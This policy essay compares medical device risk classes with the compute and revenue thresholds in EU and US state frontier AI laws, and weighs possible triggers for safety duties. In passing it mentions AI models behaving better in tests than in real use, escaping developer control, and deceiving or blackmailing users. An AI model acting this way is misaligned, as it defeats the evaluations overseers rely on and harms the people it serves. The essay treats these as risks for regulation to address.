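# Setting capability thresholds for AI safety obligations: lessons from medical device risk classes

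## How medical devices are classed and how AI laws set thresholds

Laws on advanced AI place heavier safety duties on models and developers above a threshold, which can be an amount of computing used in training, a tested ability or a level of company revenue. A developer above the threshold may have to test its model for dangerous abilities, publish a safety plan and report accidents, while a developer below it may have few or no safety duties. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have all enacted such thresholds since 2024.

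Medical device law has used tiers for much longer than AI law. Since 1976, the United States has sorted devices into three risk classes, each with its own duties. Regulators have exempted old products, cleared new ones because they resembled old ones, fought over moving devices between classes, and sometimes learned from patients' injuries that a device's class was too low. People who set and revise AI thresholds can study this record, provided they know how each system works.

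### The three US device classes

Before 1976, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could in most cases act against a dangerous device only after it went on sale. Injuries from the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device sold in the early 1970s, added to the pressure on Congress to change that. The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 gave the FDA power to review devices before sale. Because a bandage doesn't need as close a review as a pacemaker, Congress told the agency to sort devices into classes first, with advice from panels of outside experts.

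The FDA classifies types of device, not individual products. Federal regulations list about 1,700 types, from toothbrushes to artificial hearts, and each entry describes the type and gives its class. The maker of an ordinary product can usually look up the product's class in an afternoon.

By statute, a device's class depends on which controls would give "reasonable assurance" that it is safe and effective. People often describe the classes as low, moderate and high risk, as does the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), but that description differs a little from the statutory test.

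- **Class I** covers devices for which general controls are enough. These are the baseline duties that apply to every class: the maker registers its factory, lists its products with the FDA, follows manufacturing quality rules, labels honestly and reports injuries.
- **Class II** covers devices for which general controls fall short, but for which regulators know enough to write special controls. These are requirements for one type of device, such as a performance standard, a particular laboratory test, a warning on the label or a register of patients.
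- **Class III** covers devices that support life, matter greatly to health or might pose an unreasonable risk, and for which nobody can yet show that the other controls would suffice. They need premarket approval (PMA), in which the maker proves safety and effectiveness with its own evidence.

A device can be in Class III because it is dangerous or because too little is known about it. The second reason is why a type of device that first appeared after 1976 starts in Class III automatically, however harmless it looks, and stays there until the FDA decides otherwise.

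There are four routes to market. The lightest is exemption, which lets makers of most Class I devices and some Class II devices start selling without any review, provided they meet the general controls. The most common route for Class II devices is 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The maker notifies the FDA at least 90 days before it plans to sell and argues that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market, called the predicate. If the FDA agrees, the new device takes the predicate's class instead of being automatically placed in Class III. The steps of that comparison and the problems it has caused are covered later.

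De Novo classification is for low- or moderate-risk devices that have no predicate. The maker asks the FDA to place the device in Class I or II, and the agency writes special controls if the device needs them. A successful request also creates a new device type, which later makers can use as a predicate. Everything else goes through premarket approval (PMA).

Medical software that uses AI already goes through this system. According to the Congressional Research Service, the FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices by June 2026, starting in 1995, most of them for radiology, cardiology and neurology. The FDA put most of them in Class II and cleared them through the 510(k) pathway. It did not appear to have authorised any device built on generative AI. The class of each device depends on its medical use, not on how much computing went into training its software.

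### A tongue depressor and a heart valve

FDA regulations place tongue depressors in Class I and exempt them from 510(k), so no FDA reviewer looks at them before they reach a clinic. A company that sells them must register with the FDA, list the product, label it truthfully, and keep a file of complaints. If the tongue depressors are not sold as sterile, the company is also exempt from most of the manufacturing quality rules.

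A replacement heart valve is a Class III device. Its maker starts with bench tests, in which a machine puts the valve through years' worth of heartbeats to see how it wears, and usually does animal studies too. The maker then needs permission from the FDA and a hospital ethics board before it can put the valve in a patient, even for research. After a clinical trial, it submits a premarket approval (PMA) application with the trial data, the laboratory results and a full description of how it makes the valve. FDA staff review the application, may put it before a panel of outside experts, and normally inspect the factory. The law gives the agency 180 days, but the review often takes longer.

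Approval covers only that valve from that maker. A competitor with a similar design must submit its own evidence. This is the sharpest difference from 510(k), where a maker can rely mostly on its device's resemblance to another company's product. The FDA may also attach conditions, such as a study that follows patients for years after surgery. Later changes that affect safety or effectiveness generally require a supplement to the approval. The Congressional Research Service describes the exception, which is a change that fits a plan the maker and the FDA agreed on in advance.

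### How the European Union classes devices

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has four classes, I, IIa, IIb and III. Manufacturers determine a device's class themselves by applying 22 rules, rather than looking it up in a long list of device types. The rules depend mainly on what the device is for, how far it enters the body, whether it has a power source, and how long it stays in place. Use for under an hour is "transient", use for up to 30 days is "short term", and anything longer is "long term". A tongue depressor is in Class I because it enters only the mouth, for a few seconds. A heart valve is in Class III because it is a long-term implant in direct contact with the heart.

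The makers of most Class I products declare for themselves that their products meet the rules. Devices in higher classes need a certificate from a notified body, which is an organisation, usually a private company, that a national authority has designated to check devices. The maker chooses the notified body and pays it. Higher classes get a more thorough check, which for a Class III implant includes the design file and the clinical evidence. No single European agency approves devices as the FDA does.

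### What training compute measures

The AI laws first test a model's training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train it, and do not sort models by purpose. Training compute is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals.

A rough formula gives the total for a typical language model:

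training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. The formula multiplies by 6 because each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token and about four more when the training program works out how to adjust that parameter. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives roughly 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold of 10^25 and below the American states' threshold of 10^26.

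The abbreviation causes confusion because engineers also use FLOPS to mean operations per second, a measure of chip speed. Even CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI laws, mistakenly describes the legal thresholds as operations per second. The thresholds are total numbers of operations, regardless of how quickly chips perform them. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations per second would reach 10^25 operations in about 29 days and 10^26 in about 290.

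The three state laws add up the computation used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification by the developer. A developer that used 8 × 10^25 operations on a base model and another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning has therefore crossed the 10^26 threshold. The EU Act refers to the "cumulative" computation used for training. Computation used to answer users' questions is not training and does not count.

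### The AI lines now in law

The European Commission's *Article 51*, an online text of the EU AI Act as of 27 July 2026, gives three ways for a general-purpose model to become a systemic-risk model, the Act's upper tier. Evaluation can show that the model has "high impact capabilities", the Commission can designate it, or its training compute can exceed 10^25 FLOP, in which case the law presumes that it has those capabilities. Regulation 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) dates to 8 July 2026, amended the Act but did not change the 10^25 figure.

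A provider can rebut the presumption that a model above the compute threshold poses systemic risk. Article 52 of the amended AI Act, set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. In the same notice, the provider may argue that this particular model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of persuading the Commission, and if it fails, the model stays in the systemic-risk tier. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute.

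The state laws class a foundation model, meaning a general one trained on broad data, as a "frontier model" if its training used more than 10^26 operations. They don't exempt models above that threshold or add models below it, whatever those models can do. CSIS traces the high American figures to President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023. California enacted its version first, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation, reproduces the full text. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a rewritten version in March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). The rewritten text is the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

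California's start date comes from DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The European start dates come from the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, which lists the start of the duties and the start of enforcement separately. The size of the European fines comes from Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. In the table, "large" means a developer with more than $500 million in revenue.

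| Law | Trigger | Main duties | Start | Maximum penalty | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | More than 10^25 FLOP (presumption), high-impact capabilities found by evaluation, or designation by the Commission | Notify the Commission; test the model, including adversarial tests; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents without undue delay; secure the model against cyberattack | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission; Osborne Clarke; European Parliament; Stan |
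| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; extra duties above $500 million in revenue | All frontier developers: transparency report for each new model; incident reports within 15 days. Large: also a published safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation, large developers only | AGORA; DLA Piper |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | As California, but incident reports within 72 hours. Large: also a disclosure statement, renewed every two years | 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one, large developers only | New York State Senate |
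| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | As California, but incident reports within 72 hours. Large: also a yearly disclosure statement and a yearly independent audit | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one, large developers only | Illinois General Assembly |

The European threshold applies to models, so a provider of any size has the full set of duties once its model is in the systemic-risk tier. These include the basic duties of every general-purpose model provider, such as technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of the basic duties unless the model is in the systemic-risk tier.

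Under the states' laws, a company that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer. It is also a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

Three hypothetical companies that all sell in Europe and the three states would have different duties. The first has $2 billion in revenue and trains a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Its model falls in Europe's systemic-risk tier, but the company has no duties under the state laws. The second is a well-funded start-up with $100 million in revenue and a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. In Europe it has the same duties as any other provider in the systemic-risk tier. In the states it must report critical safety incidents and publish a short transparency report covering items such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. It does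 not need a safety framework. The civil penalties in all three statutes apply only to large developers, so the attorney general could not fine the start-up under those statutes for failing to publish or report. The third company has $2 billion in revenue and a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, so everything in the table applies to it.

A company's revenue doesn't affect how its medical devices are classed. A small company with a new heart valve pays lower FDA fees than a large company would, but needs the same approval.

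The state laws don't cover a company that only builds on someone else's model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) interprets the New York act as excluding firms that use, host or license a model or reach it through a paid connection. California and New York both define a frontier developer as one that has itself used, or intends to use, the threshold amount of computing, which supports that interpretation. Because intent is enough, a company can become a frontier developer before it finishes its training run.

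The state duties centre on "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. CSIS finds the European scheme broader in every respect. It covers more models, and the risks it addresses also include large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

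A large developer must describe in its safety framework the capability thresholds it uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The legislatures set the compute threshold themselves but left the capability thresholds to the companies.

None of the four laws requires a regulator's approval before release. New York and Illinois forbid large developers to operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement, but that statement is a form listing names, addresses and owners, which makes it closer to factory registration than to PMA. Incident reports and the ban on misleading statements about risk resemble the general controls that apply to a tongue depressor. The European duties go further, because providers must test their models and reduce the risks they find, and since August 2026 the Commission can evaluate models itself and restrict access to them. Morrison Foerster's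 *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) singles out the yearly audit in Illinois as the main departure from the California and New York laws. The private auditor is somewhat like a notified body, but reports on whether the developer followed the law and its own framework rather than certifying the model.

Congress has not enacted a threshold. A bipartisan discussion draft from 2026, the Great American AI Act, would keep the 10^26 threshold and bar states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), the state frontier laws would probably be among the most affected. The draft would also add a revenue floor of $50 million for frontier developers, which would exempt the smallest companies from even the basic duties.

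### Four decisions in any system of tiers

A medical device's class depends on its intended use, the harm that could result and how much regulators know about it. An AI model's tier depends mostly on training compute, though Europe can also use capability and the three states also set a revenue threshold. A device of an unfamiliar type starts in the highest class, and its maker must make the case for a lower one. By contrast, an AI model trained with too little compute starts outside the tier, and in those states no official can bring it in.

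Risk tiers also have to account for products already on the market. Congress let devices sold before 28 May 1976 stay on sale, and some high-risk types remained for decades before the FDA required PMA evidence for them. Under the state AI laws, the treatment of older models depends on the duty. A developer must issue a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model, so a model that was already out needs none. The duty to report incidents covers all of a developer's frontier models, including old ones. Europe gave providers of older models extra time to comply.

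New versions are a harder problem for AI than for most devices because developers change their models so often. A device maker that changes its product may need a new 510(k) or a PMA supplement, and the FDA has rules and guidance on which changes count. The state AI laws use the term "substantially modified" model without defining it. Large developers must explain in their own frameworks how they decide when a modification requires a new report, so the company that would have to write the report initially decides whether it is needed. New York's new AI office could tighten this using its power to make rules under the act.

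Finally, someone must be able to change a tier. The FDA can move a type of device up or down by formal order, though the effort required has varied greatly between devices. In Europe, the Commission can amend the 10^25 figure through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. Recital 111 of the AI Act, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes the figure as an initial one that should change as algorithms and hardware improve. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the state law's definitions every year, the first due by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can change the 10^26 figure.

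## How far the comparison between devices and AI models holds

People who want an "FDA for AI" usually have drug approval in mind, not device classes. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called for an FDA-style approval system in October 2026 (Shibu, 2026, *He Helped Create Modern AI*). Three months earlier, the White House's departing AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, had ruled out both an "FDA for AI" and formal licensing (PYMNTS, 2026, *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'*). Both men were talking about approval before release. Device law requires this mainly for Class III devices, and the AI laws now in force don't require it. Someone can therefore object to FDA-style approval without objecting to tiers.

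### What approval regulation needs

Carpenter and Ezell (2024) test the analogy most carefully, in *An FDA for AI?* Daniel Carpenter is a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA's regulation of drugs. They define approval regulation as a regime in which a regulator requires a firm to test its product before taking a further step, such as selling it, and then uses the test data to decide whether the firm may go ahead. Premarket approval (PMA) meets this definition. President Biden's 2023 executive order does not, because it required some developers to report test results but gave nobody a veto. The European and state AI laws also fall outside the definition.

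The veto changes what firms do long before the regulator uses it. A firm will run more tests if it expects the regulator to set a higher bar than its own managers would. It also has good reason to keep the regulator's trust, because it will need approval for later products, and in medicine the newest products earn the most.

This works in medicine because the regulator can identify what it regulates, such as a molecule or a Class III device. It also knows which firms make the product, which injuries to look for and when a firm is running a trial. Doctors and insurers help because a company can't easily sell an unapproved product through them. Carpenter and Ezell ask whether these conditions hold for the most advanced AI, and group the problems into scope, observability and enforceability.

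Scope covers what and whom the regulator regulates. A developer or customer can alter a model's risks by retraining it slightly or connecting it to software that lets it act, and it is then unclear whether the result is a new product. Regulators can learn about a hip implant by combining reports from thousands of patients who have the same one, but reports about many altered copies of a model may not be comparable. An unreleased model can also pose a risk that a failed drug on a shelf does not, because a thief could copy its weights, the file of numbers that training produces. A regulator might therefore have to approve the training run. A few large developers could staff a compliance department, but cheaper training methods could bring in many small ones that can't. Firms that build products on someone else's model often lack the information they need to test it.

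The first problem with observability is knowing what to test for. Toxicologists have long measured how often drugs damage the liver. With AI, people can name some harms but cannot estimate their probability, which economists call Knightian uncertainty, and there may be other harms that nobody has imagined. Red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, is biased towards the scenarios testers think of. Carpenter and Ezell compare it to the financial stress tests run before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better in tests than in use.

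The second problem is checking that firms do the tests. Even after decades of supervision, drug companies often fall behind. Five years after the FDA approved one group of drugs, their makers had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do follow-up studies. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and AI developers face nothing comparable.

AI regulation has an advantage only in enforcement, because large training runs use so much computing power that data centre operators or governments might detect an unreported one. A laboratory in another country could still train a model out of the regulator's reach, and because the harm could cross borders, common international rules would matter more than they do for drugs.

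Carpenter and Ezell see two main obstacles: enforcing the rules and, perhaps more important, the absence of established indicators of catastrophic risk. They don't regard either as permanent. The first federal drug law, in 1906, let the government inspect drugs and remove them from sale but gave it no veto over new ones. Premarket review was added in the 1930s and a requirement to prove effectiveness in 1962, after pharmacology and statistics had improved. They think this gradual learning is the part of the analogy worth keeping. Governments could start with registration and incident reports, use the results to standardise tests, and decide later whether a veto makes sense. They acknowledge that the worst harm could occur before governments have learned enough from this process.

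Some of these objections apply to any threshold, whether or not the regulator has a veto. The state laws have the scope problem, for example, because they don't define a "substantially modified" model. The lack of good risk measures matters less for those laws, because a regulator that only receives frameworks and incident reports never has to decide whether a model is safe enough to sell.

### Where three studies disagree

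AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) grew out of a meeting of experts on the FDA, the drug industry and AI. The institute, a policy research group, thinks FDA-style tools fit best when applied to specific applications, because a reviewer can ask whether a product works for a particular purpose. It doubts that anyone can list the possible harms of the underlying base models in advance. For those models, it suggests the rules for systemic risk in finance as a better guide, with mandatory documentation of the models and their training data as a minimum. It also criticises AI policy for addressing harm without requiring proof of benefit. An FDA reviewer can accept a drug's side effects because trials show how the drug helps patients, but no comparable evidence exists for most AI systems.

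*Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, a 2025 study for Microsoft by Aboy and Minssen, describes medical device testing as a process that spans a device's life. Laboratory tests and clinical studies set a baseline before sale, and data from real use then feed into compliance and improvements. Timo Minssen, a law professor in Copenhagen, went further in an interview for the Microsoft Research podcast series *AI Testing and Evaluation*. He said that continued testing could justify moving an AI device to a lower risk category as well as a higher one, because the device can improve or get worse after sale. Minssen supports strict premarket testing for implants and life-sustaining devices, but only where the authorities have the money and staff to enforce it, and he thinks the same scrutiny can be out of proportion for low-risk products.

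The sources disagree most sharply about timing. AI Now holds that a regulator is strongest before a product goes on sale, and that its power and track record are both much weaker afterwards. If so, Carpenter and Ezell's gradual approach starts with the weakest tools. Minssen puts far more trust in monitoring after sale. AI Now better explains why companies cooperate, since a drug maker that hides bad news risks its next approval, while an AI developer has no next approval to lose. But Minssen's argument is stronger for products that keep changing, because a single review before release can't establish whether they are safe.

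Carpenter and Ezell also disagree with AI Now about what to regulate. They focus on the frontier model and ask whether the conditions for approving it could develop, while AI Now would mostly reserve approval for the application layer. *Safe before sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2023), which AI Now cites for its account of the device process, is more hopeful about extending this kind of oversight to foundation models. It draws lessons for them from the FDA's oversight at every stage from design to monitoring.

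Neither AI Now nor Carpenter and Ezell say much about the lower device classes, which are the closest thing in medicine to a law that requires reports but not approval. NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, did consider them in *Food and Drug Regulation* (2024). It suggests that notifying the regulator before sale, as is required for Class II devices, could suit limited-risk AI systems, but warns that the burden could slow development.

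### Four differences, and what each does to the lessons

A device's class depends on its stated use, but a general-purpose model has no stated use. Chad Atalla, who works on AI evaluation at Microsoft, said in the same Microsoft Research podcast that nobody knows exactly which task to test these systems on. *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* (2025), Microsoft Research's summary of case studies from eight fields, reports a similar difficulty in genome editing and nanoscience, where experts found risks easier to assess once somebody had applied the technology to a particular purpose.

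The FDA now faces this problem too, and in August 2026 it published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. According to Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the paper proposes to judge risk by how independently the device acts and how much its output matters to the patient. Part of the premarket evaluation would resemble how doctors are trained and assessed, with tests of general competence as well as single procedures. A model developer could file information about its model with the agency, but Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that the filing would not authorise the model for any medical use. Each device maker would still have to prove its own product safe and effective. So far, the FDA's approach to general-purpose models is to keep regulating their use. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI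 Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) notes that the paper changes no policy and leaves open whether the agency has the legal authority to carry out these ideas.

Device regulators rely most on a product's intended use to classify it, but AI law doesn't use intended use to set a model's tier, even though a state transparency report must list it. This difference badly weakens any lesson from devices about which class a product belongs in. Lessons about what companies and regulators do once the tiers exist still apply, because they don't depend on intended use.

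The second difference is that device injuries usually happen to one patient at a time, so reviewers can count them. If 300 patients in a trial have a new implant and none suffers a given complication, reviewers can use a standard statistical rule to conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 3 in 300, or 1%. They cannot do this calculation for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, because there are no past cases to count.

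AI developers therefore measure proxies, such as how well a model answers questions about growing a virus. Drug regulators also use proxies, which they call surrogate endpoints. For example, they may accept a shrinking tumour as a sign that a medicine will prolong life, but they can later check whether the patients lived longer. Atalla says that AI evaluation relies on proxies by default, and that few studies of long-term effects test whether the proxies are any good. The device record is thus a poor source of numbers for AI risk, but its cases of correction after injuries become more worrying, because a system that waits for injuries fails if the first one is a catastrophe. Smaller AI harms, such as fraud, recur and can be counted, so the device experience with incident reports remains useful for them.

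Whether an AI model is easier to withdraw than a medical device depends on who holds its weights. A device maker can stop sales and take back stock, although an implant already inside a patient may have to stay there. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off for every customer within hours, faster than any device recall. If the weights have been published or stolen, anyone with a copy can keep running and changing the model, whatever the developer or a court decides. Lessons from device recalls are therefore too pessimistic for closed models and too optimistic for open ones. For open models, imposing duties before release matters much more, and an exemption for older products is harder to reverse.

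AI models also change faster than some devices. A heart valve's design can stay much the same for years, while leading AI developers release new versions within months. If reclassification took two years and a developer updated its model every four months, it would release six versions by the time of the decision. Atalla doubts that studies on the scale of late-stage drug trials could be completed before each release and suggests running them in the background instead. Britain's device regulator has met the same difficulty in medicine. The UK government's *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report* lists frequent updates, and intended purposes that drift as the software evolves, among its unresolved challenges.

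The speed at which AI models change makes the device rules on evidence harder to copy, since many of them depend on a product staying the same long enough for a trial. It also strengthens every warning about slow revision. Microsoft's eight case studies support those warnings. Experts in all eight fields agreed that early design choices matter because regulators find them hard to scale down or undo later.

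### Risk estimates and legal categories

These differences most weaken the lessons about how likely a product is to hurt people and how much testing is enough to find out. Those lessons depend on patients, trials and a stated use, and very little of that carries over to a general-purpose model.

Lessons about how legal categories work in practice apply to AI as well as devices because they depend on ordinary incentives. A company with a product in a light tier will resist a move to a heavier one, whether it sells hip implants or language models. If the lighter tier requires little evidence, the regulator will have little to justify the move. If a definition lets a company decide for itself whether its product is new, the company will be tempted to decide that it isn't. The device record also covers fifty years of decisions about classes, while the oldest state AI law has been in force for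 less than a year.

Even these lessons need care. The FDA deals with thousands of manufacturers, while the frontier AI laws cover a small number of very large developers, any of which can directly lobby the legislature that set the threshold. Carpenter and Ezell point out that Europe, which long had looser drug rules than the United States, moved towards the stricter American ones, though many people would expect competition between countries to lower standards. The device record can show that a problem is likely under certain rules, but each comparison also requires checking whether AI law has those rules.

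### The case against product classes

Some critics think sorting AI models into classes is a mistake, however well classes work in medicine. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, would by default apply each industry's existing laws to AI, so that the rules depend on how the AI is used. AI Now similarly objects to compute thresholds because the danger of a system depends heavily on where people use it. Both are right that a medical chatbot and a spam filter built on the same model need different rules. But a sector regulator oversees a product only once it enters the sector. No sector regulator is responsible for a model that helps someone build a weapon, or for weights stolen before any product exists, and the frontier laws target dangers like these.

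Others would put the duties on the company instead of the model. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, proposes independent standards and audits of the safety systems that AI companies already have. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026) discusses a body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that supervises American stockbrokers. In medicine too, Onitiu, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023) argue in *Thinking around Corners* that regulators should look at how developers make decisions about safety rather than fixate on isolated risks.

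A third group objects to licensing of any kind. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, critics quoted by the AI Now Institute, warn that premarket approval for algorithms would cause technological stagnation. Minssen's account of devices partly supports that worry, because years of trials can cost millions of dollars and keep small firms out. The worry applies less to the state laws, which exempt small developers from the heaviest duties.

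Carpenter and Ezell argue that a government can combine regulatory models. Drug approval has always operated alongside lawsuits, professional rules and inspections of companies, and they see no reason for AI to be different. Supervising companies still requires a threshold. A FINRA for AI would need a rule for which firms have to join, and firms that narrowly fell outside the rule would have the same reasons to stay outside it.

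## Choosing what puts a model in a tier

Any rule that gives some developers heavier duties needs a trigger, the fact about a model or company that puts it in the tier. Device law relies on intended use. For AI, legislators and researchers have also proposed training compute, measured capability, the developer's revenue or spending, and the number of users. A trigger is more useful if it tracks risk closely, if officials can know it before release and check it without much effort, and if companies can't easily adjust their products or accounts to stay out of the tier.

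| Trigger | How closely it tracks risk | Known before release? | Cost of checking | How a company could stay out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Closely for products with one job, barely for general-purpose models | Yes | Low: officials read the label and advertising | Describe the product more modestly |
| Training compute | Loosely | Yes, usually before training starts | Low, once the rules settle what counts | Rely more on computing at the time of use, or build on an existing model |
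| Measured capability | Most closely, if the tests work | Only late in training or after it | High: tests need experts and time | Test weakly, or avoid looking |
| Revenue or spending | Indirectly, through who can afford the strongest models | Yes, from accounts and budgets | Fairly low | Split the company, or relabel spending |
| Number of users | Closely for harms that grow with use, poorly for rare catastrophes | No | Low for hosted models, very high for downloaded ones | Count accounts differently |

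### Intended use

The FDA works out a device's intended use from its label, its advertising and whatever else the maker says about it. An app that counts a runner's heartbeats for fitness generally needs no clearance. If the company advertises the same app as a way to detect an irregular heartbeat, it is selling a medical device. Officials can check the intended use before sale by reading documents.

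Because the maker writes the label, it can describe the device modestly and have it placed in a lower risk class. But it must then leave the more valuable claim out of its advertising, so it loses sales. An AI developer doesn't lose sales this way, because its customers want a general assistant. That description is truthful, but a regulator can't learn from it whether the model could help with weapons or cyberattacks.

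Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue against basing frontier AI rules on how models are used. Some of the dangers that concern them, such as a model that deceives people, arise during training, and users are unlikely to spot them. A duty on users makes no sense if they are the people the model might blackmail. Use-based rules would also require legislators to list the risky uses of a general-purpose model in advance.

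Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect use-based rules to be more burdensome, because far more companies use models than build them. Their example is HB 1709, a Texas bill under consideration until March 2025. It would have required impact assessments for AI that materially affected someone's access to a job, a loan or another important service. The bill defined a decision so broadly that an employer advertising a vacancy on social media might have had to assess the algorithm that chose who saw the advert. That problem came at least as much from the loose definition as from regulating by use, and a tighter bill could have avoided it. Ball and Ramakrishnan also set aside AI built for a single task, such as processing insurance claims. For those systems, intended use probably works about as well as it does for medical devices.

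### Training compute as a first filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made an influential case for using compute, but only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Regulators would then use evaluations and other evidence to decide which safeguards each model needed.

Compute suits that job for practical reasons. Models trained with more of it have generally been more capable. Developers plan their computing budgets well ahead, so they know before training starts whether they will cross the threshold, and the cloud company renting out the chips can help verify the figure. High thresholds also leave out small firms. In 2024, training a model with more than 10^26 operations cost over $100 million, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI. The main drawback it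 lists is that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself only a proxy for risk. A compute threshold can therefore track risk poorly.

One cause of drift is algorithmic progress, meaning better training methods that get the same ability from less computing. Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. If that rate continued, an ability that took 10^26 operations at the start would need far fewer two years later:

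10^26 × (1/2)^(24/8) = 1.25 × 10^25

A regulator could lower the threshold to keep up, but the lower figure would also catch weaker models whose developers had trained them inefficiently.

Reinforcement learning causes a different problem, because models trained with equal amounts of compute can now have very different abilities. When governments wrote the first compute thresholds, developers used about 99% of a model's training compute for pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained with much more reinforcement learning to reason through a question before answering. By mid-2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan report, industry observers put the share of compute used after pre-training at 10 to 20%. The state laws include this compute in their totals. But OpenAI also released a much smaller version, o1-mini, which outperformed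 many leading models in mathematics and coding, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think its training compute almost certainly fell below 10^26 operations.

Critics also doubt that a model's total training compute is as easy to calculate as defenders of the measure suggest. If a developer uses one model to write training data for another, regulators must decide whether the computing that produced the data counts. They must also decide how to count a training run that crashes and restarts, or an experimental technique that fails to improve the model. If models one day keep learning while customers use them, all of their computing might count as training. If two states answered these questions differently, the same model could be in the tier in one state and outside it in the other. This is a problem for a developer whose model is near the threshold, but not for one whose model is several times above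 it.

The most serious objection concerns inference, the computing that a model uses when it answers. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model with 100 billion parameters needs roughly 2 × 10^11 operations for each token. Suppose a user has it attempt a hard problem 1,000 times, writing 10,000 tokens each time, and keeps the best attempt:

1,000 × 10,000 × 2 × 10^11 = 2 × 10^18 operations

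That is one five-millionth of the European threshold. The extra attempts may solve a problem that a single attempt would not, but they add nothing to the model's training total.

Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, examines this gap. Neither the EU's threshold nor the one in President Biden's executive order took inference into account. Ansari gives a hypothetical example in which an ability that needs 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in a model that uses more computation when answering. Drawing on earlier work by Pistillo and Villalobos, Ansari lists inference as one of several ways around a threshold. A developer could instead fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse components of other models or expand a model it already has.

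Ansari would still use training compute as a first screen and add controls on inference. The paper rates twenty possible controls and finds that fifteen rely on technology that commercial providers already use. But that rating assumes a cooperative provider and a user of low or medium skill. None of the twenty was adequate against a government that ran models itself and wanted to evade the rules, and the ratings don't cover models that people run on their own hardware. Monitoring individual queries also intrudes on users' privacy much more than checking a training run does. Inference compute is therefore a poor replacement for training compute as the trigger, even though it explains much of what training compute misses.

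These objections matter differently for a filter than for a final classification. If a filter catches a harmless model, the developer pays for an unnecessary evaluation, but if it misses a dangerous one, nobody may be obliged to evaluate that model at all. Heim and Koessler's scheme therefore works well when the threshold catches too many models but badly when it catches too few, and both inference and better algorithms make it more likely to catch too few. The Commission's power to designate models gives the EU a backstop that the three states lack.

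### Capability thresholds in company policies

A capability threshold avoids one of the proxies because it is based directly on what a model can do. The best-developed examples are in the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all of which include a threshold for help with biological weapons.

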